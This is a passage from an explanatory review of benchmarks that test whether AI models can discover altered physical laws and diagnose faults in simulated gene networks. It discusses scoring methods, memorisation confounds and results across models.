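More data barely improved how often GPT-6 Astra exactly recovered the historical counterfactuals. Even when it chose its own experiments, it succeeded in one run out of 60, compared with 38 on the originals. Two features of the test contribute to this drop, and they would do so even if the model did not treat the old law as true.

The first is the length of the altered formulas. Zhao and colleagues list three changes to Kepler's law. The exponent on the orbit's size goes from 1.5 to 1, a further exponent of 0.80 is added, and a new term makes the period depend jointly on the orbit's size and eccentricity (how elongated it is). Each law has only one counterfactual, so the one for Kepler's law presumably combines all three changes. That would turn a formula familiar to physics students into one that is very hard to guess. In NewtonBench, additions of this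 kind lowered PySR's score from 83.3% to zero.

Strict marking also lowers exact-match scores. When GPT-6 Astra had both historical formulas in front of it and the original was true, its predictions were accurate in all 60 runs, but only 49 passed the exact match. The model had no formula to discover in those runs, so the other 11 must have failed for a different reason, perhaps because it had rounded a constant or simplified an expression. In open discovery, exact matching also failed about a third of the answers on historical originals, although all of them predicted accurately.

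Strict marking still matters because a polynomial that fits the permitted range may be useless outside it, as the quadratic curve was at distance 16, and does not show which quantities interact. GPT-6 Astra's scores of 95.0% and 1.7% show that it can approximate an unfamiliar world well but rarely finds the compact rule behind it. SciGame cannot show how much of that failure comes from memory, because its originals are more familiar and simpler than their counterfactuals.

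A fairer test would pair each familiar law with an altered one of the same length and allow enough measurements to determine either. NewtonBench's easy laws are close to this, since many change a single exponent and the model can take up to 200 measurements. GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer-30B recovered more than 90% of these laws exactly when they could measure them directly. In *MaD Physics* (2026), an agent failed to state most of the altered laws but recovered one in which gravity falls off as 1/r. Remembering the inverse-square law did not stop any of these models from finding a different exponent when the rest of the formula stayed simple.

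## New laws fitted to real data, and worlds with unfamiliar forces

SciGame's altered laws were both unfamiliar and longer than the originals, so its scores could not separate the effects of unfamiliarity and length. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to measure them separately in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* They tested which published formulas each model could reproduce from memory, and they built simulated worlds whose laws add new structure to published formulas.

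SciLaws-Bench has 118 problems from six disciplines and draws on 381 papers and about eight million data points. The subjects include earthquakes, the adsorption of gases, the growth of cities and the strength of gravity at different latitudes. Each problem has two forms. In the real-data task, the model gets measurements and looks for a formula that predicts unseen data better than the published ones do. In the parallel-world task, it starts with no data and has to query a simulator that runs on a hidden law. One hidden law adds a term to a published formula for earthquake shaking to account for the energy that the ground absorbs as seismic waves travel through it.

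### The carbon dioxide record and its parallel world

One of the problems is the Keeling curve, the record of carbon dioxide in the air at Mauna Loa in Hawaii since 1958. The only input is the date. To make a parallel world, several AI agents propose variants of a published formula. Automatic checks then remove variants that fit the real data badly or break scientific constraints, and a judge picks a simple and plausible one from the rest. Here the hidden law makes carbon dioxide grow exponentially above a fixed background:

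concentration = A + B·e^(k(t − T₀))

where t is the date, T₀ is a reference date, and A, B and k are constants.

Real measurements never lie exactly on such a curve. Huang and colleagues fit the hidden law to the source data and remove any trend from the differences between the data and the fitted law. Each time the model queries the simulator, the simulator picks one of these differences at random from data near the same input and adds it to the law's output. If the differences are too large, the researchers shrink them until the law accounts for at least 90% of the variance. For example, if the law's variance is 90 and the differences' variance is 40, halving the differences cuts their variance to 10, and 90/(90 + 10) is 90%. The results therefore scatter like the original data, though sometimes less.

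A model may send ten batches of queries and measure each point up to three times. On most problems, the number of different points it can measure is about the size of the real training set. On the Keeling problem, GPT-5.5 used seven batches. The first covered 12 dates about a month apart and eight more spread over the following decades, which suits a search for both a seasonal cycle and a long-term trend. It then fitted several exponential curves and a quadratic one, and submitted the quadratic:

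concentration = 369.4 + 1.88x + 0.0137x²

where x is the number of years since 2000.

GPT-5.4-mini compares each submission with the hidden law and gives it one of five marks. A formula gets 0.25 if it has only the relevant variables or the general trend, 0.5 if it has the published form, 0.75 if it also has most of the new terms, and 1 if it has the complete structure. The quadratic got 0.25.

The two kinds of curve are hard to tell apart over the dates available, so that mark may seem harsh. An exponential curve with the same value, slope and curvature in 2000 stays within 5 parts per million of GPT-5.5's quadratic from 1958 to 2026, but is about 100 parts per million higher by 2100. GPT-5.5 had also tried the right kind of curve but chose the quadratic. Huang and colleagues found a similar problem on the real-data tasks, where weaker models tried formulas as good as those of the leading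 models but submitted worse ones.

On the real Keeling data, GPT-5.5 submitted a cubic trend with a seasonal cycle and scored 0.78. A score of 0.5 means a formula predicts as well as the best published one, and 1 means perfect prediction. The model beat a formula with 12 constants from the US agency that monitors the atmosphere. Unlike the parallel world, where only the right curve earns credit, the real-data test gives a high score to any curve that predicts well.

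The reverse happened on a problem about how strongly crystals bend light of different wavelengths. The hidden law was n² = A + B/(λ² − C) + Dλ², where n is the refractive index and λ is the wavelength. GPT-5.5 tried several standard formulas. The one with the B and C term fitted best, and adding the Dλ² term reduced the error to about 0.0001. GPT-5.5 got full marks, but it scored 0.21 on the real data, well below the published formula. Equations of this form are common in crystal optics, so the hidden law was new only relative to the formula it started from, and GPT-5.5 may have recalled the Dλ² term.

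### Recall measured before the task

To find out what a model already knew, Huang and colleagues gave it the names, units and typical ranges of a problem's variables and asked for the standard formula. The model saw no measurements or reference to the source paper. It answered five times, and GPT-4.1 judged whether each answer had the same structure as the best published formula. A matching answer needed the same variables, exponents and number of terms, but its constants could differ. The researchers counted the formula as recalled if at least three of the five answers matched.

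All 14 models recalled 11 of the formulas, including the Beer–Lambert law, which relates the light a solution absorbs to its concentration. Only some models recalled another 61, and none recalled the remaining 46. Claude Opus 5.5 recalled the most, 44%, and GPT-4o-mini the fewest, 15%. To check the method, Huang and colleagues ran the same test on an older benchmark of textbook equations. Ten OpenAI models recalled an average of 59% of those equations, compared with 28% of the formulas in SciLaws-Bench.

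The table shows how often the 14 models recovered the laws of the parallel worlds, on average.

| | Formulas that every model recalled | Formulas that no model recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Number of problems | 11 | 46 |
| Published form recovered | 92% | 61% |
| Full hidden law recovered | 12–13% | 12–13% |
| Difference | 79–80 points | 48–49 points |

The models found the full law equally often in both groups, but the raw drop in the last row is much larger for the famous formulas. This is only because memory raises the score on the published part, from which the full-law score is subtracted. The raw drop is therefore misleading, since it could be taken to mean that remembering a formula makes its altered version harder to find. Huang and colleagues marked the published part and the full law separately and measured recall in advance, so they could see that memory helped with the first and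 made little difference to the second.

Comparing the models supports the same conclusion. GPT-6 recovered 42% of the full laws, the most of any model, and 39% of those based on formulas that no model recalled. It recalled only 34% of the published formulas, ten percentage points less than Claude Opus 5.5, but its average structure mark was higher, at 72.5 out of 100 against Claude's 58.7. On the Beer–Lambert problem, by contrast, all 14 models recovered the published form and none found the full law.

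The equal rates could result from two effects that cancel out. Knowing the base formula may help a model find the new terms, while the new terms in the famous group may be harder to detect. With only 11 problems in that group, a single one such as Beer–Lambert noticeably affects the average. In addition, the audit tests the formula that best predicts the real data, but the parallel world starts from the one that leaves the least systematic error, and these may differ on some problems.

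The marking also adds some uncertainty. When five experts marked 135 submissions, the judge matched their majority mark exactly in only 67% of cases, though it was within one level in 98.5%. A one-level error can decide whether a submission counts as a full recovery, though it hardly changes an average.

### Two very different correlations

Huang and colleagues also found that models that do well on the real data tend to do well in the parallel worlds. Across the 14 models, the average real-data score and the average structure mark correlate at 0.83, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 would be none. GPT-4o-mini was by far the weakest on both, but the correlation is still 0.83 without it.

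For GPT-6, the correlation across problems between beating the published formula and finding the hidden law in the problem's parallel world is only 0.06, so the first result is almost no help in predicting the second.

The two figures are compatible. General ability raises all of a model's scores, so it shows up when we compare models' averages. When we compare problems within one model, general ability is constant, so differences in score reflect what makes each problem easy or hard, and that differs between the two forms. A real-data problem is easier when the published formula leaves room for improvement. The models beat the published formula on 36% of the problems where none of them recalled it, but on only 12% of those where all of them did. A parallel world is easier when the new terms have a large effect on the readings, which need not be related to how good the published formula was.

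Chance also pushes the second figure towards zero, because it is based on single runs scored on a five-level scale, whereas averaging reduces the effect of chance on the first. A correlation of 0.06 therefore doesn't prove that the two tasks require different abilities. But it does mean that a score in one invented world is a poor guide to performance on the corresponding real problem, which matters when assessing a specific hazardous task.

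### Worlds with unfamiliar forces

In both SciLaws-Bench and the altered textbook laws of Zheng and colleagues, the tester names the variables in advance. In *DiscoverPhysics*, the model has to work out which variables matter and which objects exist. The benchmark has 22 simulated worlds of moving particles. The model releases test particles, choosing their positions and velocities and, in some worlds, their masses or charges. It also chooses when to observe them. The simulator returns their paths with 5% noise. After at most 16 rounds, the model submits a short explanation of the physics and a program that predicts the motion.

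A pass requires a squared error on unseen paths of less than a tenth of the variance in the particles' motion, and an explanation score of at least 0.9 out of 1. Claude Opus 4.6 scores the explanation using criteria that experts wrote for that world.

In one world, the force is screened, meaning it decays exponentially at long range. The screening length is 2, so the factor e^(−r/2) falls from 0.61 at distance 1 to 0.007 at distance 10. A model that measured only near the source could mistake the force for an ordinary power law, so it also needs measurements far away, where the particles hardly respond. An explanation gets full marks if it identifies the screening, puts its length between roughly 1 and 4, and correctly describes the role of each particle's properties. An explanation that describes only a general attraction gets between 0.4 and 0.6.

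Another world has a small extra dimension, which makes the force fall as 1/r² at short range and as 1/r at long range. Others have a force that periodically switches between attraction and repulsion, or a steady drift that pushes everything in one direction. The dark-matter world contains 20 visible particles and 10 that are hidden from the model.

Some of this physics is not new to the models. Screened forces are standard in nuclear physics, and one of the worlds has an inverse-square force. A model can recall many candidate laws, but it cannot recall which one governs the world it is in.

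The table shows the three models that passed most often in a single attempt.

| Model | Explanation score | Error in predicted motion | Worlds passed in one attempt | Worlds passed within five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 26.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.59 | 0.002 | 21.7% | 36.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.33 | 0.1 | 4.5% | 9.1% |

The other eight models passed at most 2.6% of the worlds in one attempt. These results date from May 2026, and leading models released since then would probably do better.

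Repeated attempts help partly because a few early choices can determine whether a run succeeds. In one run in the world where the force reverses, Claude Opus 4.7 noticed that the velocities were oscillating, measured over longer times and found the law. In another, it guessed early that the force fell as 1/r and then took measurements over shorter and shorter times, during which the force barely changed. It submitted the 1/r law after five rounds, with 11 still available.

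### Predicting motion and explaining it

GPT-5.5 predicted motion more accurately than Claude Opus 4.7 but passed fewer worlds. When the researchers varied the number of rounds, GPT-5.5's predictions kept improving, but its explanations and pass rate barely changed after the fourth round. Claude's explanations kept improving up to the sixteenth round. The researchers suggest that GPT-5.5 tends to settle on a law early and then adjust its constants.

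A formula can also predict well while containing false physics. On a SciLaws-Bench problem about how gold captures neutrons, Qwen3.7-Max produced the best-fitting formula of all the models, but it included a second absorption peak that does not appear in the data.

Another apparent gap between prediction and explanation may have arisen because the judge marked down a correct force for not naming the mathematics behind it. One world in *DiscoverPhysics* uses a fractional Laplacian, a variation on the operator that gives rise to ordinary gravity. Qwen3.5 submitted an inverse-square force, which predicted the motion almost perfectly, with a mean squared error of 0.0005. The judge gave the explanation only 0.5, on the grounds that an inverse-square force belongs to the ordinary operator. In two dimensions, however, the ordinary operator gives a force that falls as 1/r. The operator raised to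 the power one half gives exactly an inverse-square force, with a constant of 1/2π, or about 0.159. Qwen3.5's fitted constant was 0.17, which suggests that the world used that power.

A model can also identify a law correctly and still predict badly, for reasons that have little to do with scientific reasoning. In the inverse-square world, four of five GPT-5.5 runs identified the correct force but failed a test in which a particle heads straight for the source. The force becomes enormous there, so small differences in the program throw the particle far off course.

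The models' failure to propose hidden particles is better evidence of a conceptual limit. Neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 4.7 proposed them in any run. In one run, Claude measured an acceleration 6.7 times what the visible particles could produce and attributed it to noise and chaotic motion. GPT-5.5 instead proposed a spring-like pull towards the centre, or moved the visible particles along prescribed paths. In a world with three kinds of particle, the models assumed in all ten runs that every particle exerted the same force. Claude found signs of differences between particles in two of those runs but dismissed them as overfitting.

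These errors differ from those Zheng and colleagues saw, in which models reverted to a textbook formula. Here the models adopted strange forces but still assumed that the visible objects were the only ones, or that they were all alike. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 classify the 20 GPT-5.5 runs with poor predictions, and it classified nine as never having considered the right kind of law. Claude's own 30 failures were more varied, and the largest group, eight, came from experiments that could not distinguish between rival hypotheses. These counts are only a rough guide, because a model may not judge its own failures well.

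Each world's law is fixed, and the researchers have published 11 of the 22 worlds. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) already tests agents on three of the public worlds, with more noise and only ten rounds. Later models may therefore learn the public worlds' laws in training, and the 11 private worlds will become the more reliable half of the test.

### Exploration without a question

*DiscoverPhysics* tells the model to look for a law and warns it that physics may differ from our own. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) omits both the task and the warning. Its prompt begins, "Explore freely and report what you learn." The model has up to 100 turns in a simulated room with coloured balls and boxes, which it can push, throw, hold and move. It can also build apparatus, such as a pendulum or a weighing platform.

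One of the 15 scenes has ordinary physics, and each of the others changes one law. For example, heavier objects fall more slowly in one scene, and gravity rises and falls by 30% every six seconds in another. Some of the laws have no counterpart in real physics. In one scene, every third collision between the red and blue balls throws both into the air. In another, the green ball copies the red ball's launch velocity 12 seconds later.

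Another model, GPT-6.1-Sol, checks each report twice, and a report counts as a discovery only if it passes both checks. The model first checks whether the report identifies the altered law, including the objects it affects and the conditions that trigger it. It then checks whether the recorded experiments support everything the report claims.

GPT-6-Astra made a discovery in seven of its 42 runs (16.7%), and the other 11 models made none. Claude Opus 5 also identified the law in seven runs, but none of its reports passed the check on evidence. GPT-6-Astra passed that check in 97.6% of runs, usually by reporting less than the full law. In one scene, for example, it showed that two red balls attract each other but did not work out how the force depends on distance. Some of the 11 models without a discovery never found a law, while others found one but also made claims they had not tested.

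The task requires investigating unexpected results, as one successful run shows. In this scene, a force pushes the red ball north, but pushing or throwing any object switches the force off for ten seconds. GPT-6-Astra was preparing a collision test when the red ball began to move by itself. It postponed the test, measured the delay and found that pushing the blue ball reset it. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar restart but carried on with its original plan. In Dunbar's gene experiment, too, the people who found the unexpected mechanism were those who made explaining the odd result their goal.

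In another scene, a red and a blue ball changed colours when they collided and changed back when they collided again. The balls might have been swapping colours, or each might have been switching between red and blue on its own. GPT-6-Astra made two red balls collide. Both stayed red, which fits swapping, whereas switching would have turned both blue.

Yang and colleagues varied the conditions for GPT-6-Astra. The table shows the percentage of runs that passed each check.

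| Condition | Law identified | Claims supported | Discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free exploration, up to 100 turns | 19.0 | 97.6 | 16.7 |
| Told to look for altered laws, with a clue | 31.0 | 97.6 | 28.6 |
| Free exploration, up to 500 turns | 14.3 | 100.0 | 14.3 |
| No apparatus, up to 100 turns | 4.8 | 100.0 | 4.8 |

The larger budget did not help because GPT-6-Astra stopped after about 40 turns under either limit. With an explicit task and a clue, it made 12 discoveries instead of seven, though some of that difference could be luck, and the clue may have mattered more than the task. Even with both, it missed the law in more than two-thirds of its runs, so failing to notice that something was odd cannot fully explain its failures. Without apparatus, it made only two discoveries.

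The scene with ordinary physics tests for the opposite error. Across the 12 models, the judge rejected 13 of 36 reports on that scene for claiming a nonexistent anomaly or explaining normal behaviour without enough evidence. DeepSeek-Flash, for example, concluded that a grey tile had less friction than the rest of the floor because a ball travelled further on it. The ball was moving before each push, so its starting speed could explain the extra distance.

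These pass rates are harder to interpret than those in SciLaws-Bench. No human experts checked the judge, which comes from the same company as the only successful model, and no people explored the room for comparison. A person given 40 turns might also fail to notice that one ball copies another's velocity 12 seconds later. When an AI designer used the records of successful runs to create three harder scenes, GPT-6-Astra discovered none of their laws, though the judge found that the evidence supported all of the model's claims. In one of these scenes, GPT-6-Astra found that the red and blue balls repelled each other but missed that the repulsion stopped for ten seconds after any launch.

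## Invented organisms with a hidden fault

In the physics tests, models had to predict or explain what they observed. Gogleva and colleagues at the biotechnology company Relation Therapeutics built LUCA, which generates artificial organisms and also tests whether models can repair them. The model experiments on an organism with one hidden fault, names the fault, and then tries to restore the organism to health. Models can often repair an organism without correctly identifying its fault. Claude Opus 4.6 repaired all 20 organisms of medium difficulty but scored only 55% for diagnosing them.

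### A network of twenty genes

In the main experiments, each organism has 20 genes, three external signals and three measurable traits with invented names such as "stress-index". Every gene has a state between 0 (off) and 1 (fully active). Genes raise or lower one another's activity, and the signals act on some of them too. The program recalculates the states until they settle, using this rule:

new state of gene i = σ(β(Σ wᵢⱼsⱼ + cᵢ + bᵢ)) + noise

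The sum runs over all the genes. The state of gene j is sⱼ, and wᵢⱼ is gene j's influence on gene i, which is positive for activation and negative for inhibition. The input from active signals is cᵢ, and bᵢ is a constant specific to gene i. The number β controls how sharply genes respond. The sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any total into a number between 0 and 1.

The models never see this rule. They can block a gene (force it to zero), boost it to its maximum, dampen it or activate a signal. LUCA then returns the values of the three traits. The models can run up to 31 experiments, which is enough to block every gene once, but blocking and boosting each gene separately would take 40.

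After exploring, the model has to predict the joint effect of altering two genes at once. Adding their separate effects gives the wrong answer because the sigmoid flattens out. With β = 1, inputs of 0, 2 and 4 give outputs of 0.50, 0.88 and 0.98. If two genes each add 2 to an input of 0, either one alone raises the output by 0.38. Adding both effects gives 0.50 + 0.38 + 0.38 = 1.26, which is above the sigmoid's limit of 1, while the true output is 0.98.

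A solver who knows the curve can convert 0.88 back to an input of 2, add the inputs, and convert the total of 4 to 0.98. CausalSweep, one of LUCA's three conventional programs, has the update rule but not the weights, and predicts by working backwards through the sigmoid. It scored 98.3% on healthy organisms of medium difficulty. Another program, the heuristic, which blocks each gene once and adds the effects, scored 57.5%.

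These scores are the percentage of traits that the solver predicts to within 0.10. A pair of genes mostly affects one of the three traits, and the other two stay near their normal value of 0.5. The third program, which Gogleva and colleagues call random, predicts 0.5 for everything without running an experiment, and scored 63.3%. DeepSeek V3.1 scored 92.5%, Opus 90.0%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 87.5%, Qwen 3.5 86.7% and GPT-5.1 78.1%. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 both scored 66.7%, so their experiments barely improved their predictions.

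Hard organisms have more links between genes, a steeper sigmoid and five genes that the model cannot manipulate. The language models scored between 49% and 64% on these organisms, compared with 55% for CausalSweep and 35% for the other two programs.

Good predictions do not always require a thorough investigation. In organisms with 640 genes, Sonnet tested 526 and DeepSeek tested 16, yet they scored 92.6% and 91.7% on the prediction tasks. Models are instructed to save part of their budget for these tasks, so DeepSeek may have waited to see which genes a question named and then tested those. A model that does this can predict well without learning much about the rest of the network.

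### Repairing an organism by blocking the wrong gene

In a diseased organism, one gene is stuck on or off, or one signal is permanently active, which pushes at least one trait out of its healthy range. With 20 genes and three signals there are 43 possible faults, so a blind guess would be right about 2% of the time. The model must commit to a diagnosis before it can submit a repair, and it learns whether the diagnosis was right only when the session ends. Naming the right gene with the wrong kind of fault earns half marks. The rescue score is the share of abnormal traits that the repair returns to the healthy range.

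Gogleva and colleagues print one of Opus's sessions in full. Opus blocked the genes in four groups of five, found that two of the groups changed the abnormal trait, and moved on to single genes. After 21 experiments it concluded that G012 was stuck on. It then blocked G012, and all three traits returned to normal. But the fault was in G018, which was stuck off.

Such a repair can work because several genes affect each trait. If one gene raises a trait and another lowers it, losing the second gene leaves the trait too high, and blocking the first can bring it back down.

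The table gives average scores in per cent on easy, medium and hard organisms, with 20 organisms at each level. The last three rows show the conventional programs.

| Solver | Diagnosis (easy / medium / hard) | Rescue (easy / medium / hard) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.0 / 55.0 / 35.0 | 100.0 / 100.0 / 94.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.0 / 35.0 / 30.0 | 100.0 / 100.0 / 81.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 35.0 / 25.0 / 27.5 | 60.0 / 65.0 / 57.5 |
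| Qwen 3.5 | 30.0 / 20.0 / 40.0 | 100.0 / 90.0 / 84.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 20.0 / 20.0 / 30.0 | 95.0 / 90.0 / 81.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 10.0 / 15.0 / 22.5 | 25.0 / 40.0 / 15.8 |
| GPT-4o | 7.5 / 7.5 / 10.0 | 25.0 / 10.0 / 10.8 |
| CausalSweep | 0.0 / 10.0 / 55.0 | 70.0 / 65.0 / 70.8 |
| Heuristic | 30.0 / 10.0 / 15.0 | 52.5 / 70.0 / 47.5 |
| Random | 2.5 / 7.5 / 7.5 | 52.5 / 20.0 / 5.8 |

Every language model scored higher on rescue than on diagnosis, except GPT-5.1 on hard organisms. With only 20 organisms per level, the order of the models is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Opus's 55% runs from about 31% to 79%, which overlaps with Sonnet's but is well below the 100% that Opus scored on rescue.

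Rescue is easier than diagnosis because it mostly requires finding an intervention that works, whereas diagnosis requires ruling out the other faults that could produce the same results. The agent experiments on the diseased organism, so if blocking a gene returns the abnormal trait to normal, the agent has found a repair before committing to any diagnosis. Even the heuristic program, which represents the fault only as separate effects, rescued 70% of medium organisms while scoring 10% on diagnosis.

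CausalSweep predicted 93.3% of traits correctly in diseased organisms of medium difficulty but scored only 10% on diagnosis. Gogleva and colleagues conclude that diagnosis on the easier levels takes more than applying the formula. On hard organisms, however, the program diagnosed better than any language model, so what makes an organism hard for language models evidently does not make it hard for every method.

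All the solvers failed on faulty signals. A signal that is always active can look exactly like a gene that is stuck on. Activating the signal distinguishes the two, because nothing further happens if it is already active. The language models ran this test in 36 of the 56 sessions in which a signal was at fault. Only one session received any credit, and that was half marks. The instructions list a permanently active signal as a possible fault, but the models may have defaulted to looking for faults in genes, much as the models in the simulated physics worlds defaulted to treating all the particles as visible.

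The original scorer counted every healthy trait as a success, including traits that had never been abnormal, so doing nothing to an organism with one abnormal trait out of three scored 67%. A reviewer found the mistake, and the table uses corrected scores. Doing nothing still scores 15% rather than zero on medium organisms, because in three of the 20 the abnormal trait is so close to the healthy range that noise can move it inside.

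Gogleva and colleagues have also added a notice, dated November 2026, that later fixes to LUCA's code affect some results and comparisons. The figures here are therefore provisional, and the researchers plan to report new scores with a second version of LUCA. The models tested are also fairly old. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and neither LUCA paper tested newer models such as GPT-6 Astra, which may well diagnose better.

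### Distinguishing evidence and missed diagnoses

In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, the same four researchers analysed 420 sessions on 60 diseased organisms to find the step at which diagnosis fails. They first checked whether the faults could be identified at all. For each organism, they simulated every possible fault and kept those whose symptoms matched the real ones to within 0.10. They then simulated all the available interventions under each of these rival faults.

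In 14 of the 60 organisms, no other fault matched the symptoms. In 39, other faults matched but experiments could rule them out, so the cause was identifiable in 53 organisms. In the remaining seven, experiments could not rule out the other faults. The models named the exact fault in 31% of sessions on the 14 organisms, 30% on the 39 and 12% on the seven.

In 91% of the sessions on those 39 organisms, the models saw evidence that distinguished between rival faults, so missing evidence cannot explain most of the failures. But the models did little to seek out such evidence, since only 24.1% of their experiments could distinguish between rivals, compared with 19.2% of experiments chosen at random. Even at the random rate, a model that ran 12 experiments would have a 92% chance of including at least one that could. One such result is also not always enough to identify the fault, because 15 of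 the 39 organisms require a separate experiment for each rival.

A more serious qualification is that the researchers used the complete network to decide which results were distinguishing, and the models did not have it. In one session, a model blamed G008, although its earlier tests of single genes had all favoured the true fault, but not decisively. After settling on G008, it ran an experiment that returned 0.60, where a fault in G008 should have given 0.79. The researchers could calculate the 0.79 and see that the result refuted the diagnosis, but the model would have had to infer that value from two dozen readings of an organism that was already faulty. Several networks can fit the same readings and predict different values for the next one, as Gogleva and colleagues acknowledge, so some misdiagnoses may reflect a shortage of data rather than poor reasoning.

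Models diagnosed the true cause in 71% of sessions where they pushed it both up and down, 4% where they pushed it in only one direction, and none where they never tested it. Testing both ways would help because a single test cannot show that a gene responds in only one direction. If a gene is stuck on, blocking it should change the traits but boosting it should not, and if it is stuck off, the reverse holds.

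But the association may not be causal, because a model that already suspects the right gene is likely to test it again. Indiscriminate testing in both directions does not seem to help much. DeepSeek tested 43% of its targets in both directions and found the exact fault in 22% of sessions, while Opus tested 20% in both directions and found the exact fault in 53%. However, Opus had tested every gene at least once, and DeepSeek had tested only about half of them.

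Researchers have seen agents ignore their own results in chemistry tasks too (Science News, *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*).

### Supplying the predictions

To choose between two faults using an experiment, a model must predict the result each fault would produce, find the relevant result and compare it with those predictions. The researchers tested these steps separately with short written questions, or probes.

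The simplest probe gave a model two candidate faults, one experiment, the reading each fault predicted, and the observed reading. For example, if fault A predicts 0.79, fault B predicts 0.60 and the reading is 0.60, the answer is B. All seven models got at least 97% of these right. In another version, the model was assigned one of the faults as its working hypothesis. When the result favoured the other fault, the models switched at least 94% of the time.

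This is much like a comprehension check, since it requires little more than seeing which of two numbers is closer. The models did much worse when the two faults predicted almost the same reading, which made the result uninformative. The right answer was then "undetermined", but they gave it only 30% to 53% of the time and otherwise mostly picked one of the faults. When they had a working hypothesis, they abandoned it without good reason in 5 to 13 of 43 cases. Most experiments in a real session don't distinguish between rival hypotheses, so this error could do a lot of damage there.

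In the harder probes, every model read the same complete records of experiments on 43 organisms, with about 22 experiments per record. Nearly all the records came from Opus's sessions. In one version, the researchers listed what both candidate faults predicted for every experiment, along with the usual amount of noise. In another, they gave only the two candidates, so the model had to work out the predictions itself. In a third, they gave no candidates and asked the model to identify the fault. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Its last column shows how often each model succeeded in its own sessions on the same organisms.

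| Model | Two candidates, predictions supplied | Two candidates, predictions withheld | No candidates | Own sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 65 | 58 | 58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 58 | 47 | 44 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95 | 70 | 49 | 28 |
| GPT-4o | 98 | 74 | 37 | 9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 91 | 56 | 42 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 95 | 51 | 51 | 16 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 88 | 53 | 77 | 26 |

The models scored between 88% and 100% when the predictions were supplied, so they could find the decisive result in a long record. Their scores fell to between 51% and 74% without the predictions, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers conclude that the models fail mainly at working out what each hypothesis predicts. Scores fell similarly on records from Qwen's sessions, from 84–95% to 37–72%.

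The drop is convincing, but the task combines two difficulties. To derive a prediction, a model must work out how the genes affect one another and then calculate what a particular fault would do to them. The researchers limited answers to 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words, which leaves little room to simulate two faults across 22 experiments. In the dispute over letter puzzles, GPT-4 improved greatly once it could use code to count. A model that could fit a simulated network to the record might improve here too.

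Qwen's results also fit the explanation poorly. It named the exact fault in 77% of the records when it could choose from dozens of possibilities, but picked correctly between two only 53% of the time. A model that can name the fault unaided should find it at least as easily on a list of two. The two-choice format may account for part of the drop, because prompting some models to compare two candidates in detail may have made their reasoning worse.

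The last two columns suggest that the choice of experiments mattered after all. GPT-4o found 9% of the faults from its own experiments and 37% from the supplied records, and Qwen's rate rose from 26% to 77%. Opus's and Sonnet's rates hardly changed. The weaker models may have collected worse data or managed the whole session poorly. The supplied records may also have given them a hint, since the genes Opus chose to retest could point to the likely fault.

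### Reversed signs and real gene names

Nobody can look up G012, but a model might still rely on general expectations about genes. Gogleva and colleagues ran two controls to check whether this affected the scores. Both controls used healthy organisms, so they tested prediction and not diagnosis.

The first control reversed the sign of every influence in 20 medium organisms, turning activators into inhibitors and vice versa. If the models relied on how real gene networks usually behave, they should have done worse on the reversed organisms. Six of the seven models showed no significant difference, and GPT-4o did 7.5 points better on the reversed organisms (p = 0.017). The confidence intervals are wide enough to allow an effect of roughly 15 points.

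This control is a fairly mild challenge to memory. Reversing G007's influence contradicts no particular belief, because nothing in the name implies that it activates anything. The reversal only changes the overall balance, from about 30% inhibiting links to about 70%. Dunbar, by contrast, taught people to expect activation before testing them on genes that worked by inhibition.

The other control replaced the invented labels with the names of real human genes, such as TP53 and BRCA1, which are well known for their roles in cancer. Opus and DeepSeek worked on organisms with invented or real names, and were told either that biological knowledge was irrelevant or that they could use it. Across 320 sessions, real names changed the average score by at most 5.8 points. Scores were lower with real names in six of the eight comparisons, but none of these decreases was significant.

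The researchers assigned the names at random. A gene called TP53 could have any position in the network, so knowing what TP53 does in human cells could not help a model predict anything. The control therefore tests whether familiar names make a model's predictions worse, and they did little harm to these two models' predictions. It does not measure how much true knowledge helps. In SynthWorlds, where the real names came with true facts, removing the names lowered scores considerably.

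Names can greatly affect a model's performance on real biological data. When *GenoMorph* (Halder, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) replaced gene names with anonymous symbols in questions about inherited disease, a text-only Qwen3 model's score fell by about 40 points.

Real names can also stop a model from following the data. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, gave agents questions about gene activity in individual cells. Agents running on Claude models answered 95% of the questions correctly with the data and 83% without it. Zhang and Li then edited the data to support a different answer. On ten tasks about genes, agents followed the edited data in 58% of runs when they could see the real names and 93% when the names were hidden. In one run, the researchers had deleted the correct gene, PECAM1, from the data, and the agent noticed that it was missing but chose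 it anyway.

The two results are compatible. A familiar name has little effect when its usual meaning is plainly irrelevant to the data, as in an organism with shuffled labels, but it interferes with a model's reasoning from the data when the model's prior knowledge appears to supply the answer. LUCA's naming control tests only the first case, so it cannot rule out the kind of interference that Zhang and Li found.

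### Differences from experiments on real cells

A biologist who experiments on real cells uses prior knowledge to decide where to start. *BioDiscoveryAgent* (Roohani, Lee and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this helps by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose genes to disrupt, using results from past laboratory screens. The aim was to find genes that affect production of interferon-gamma, an immune protein. The model chose 32 genes in each of 30 rounds.

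The model did well in the early rounds when it knew the aim but saw no results. When it saw results but did not know the aim, it started badly and later overtook the version without results. It did best when it had both the aim and the results. LUCA measures how well a model learns from results when it starts with no useful knowledge, so it could underrate a model whose main strength is knowing which genes to try first.

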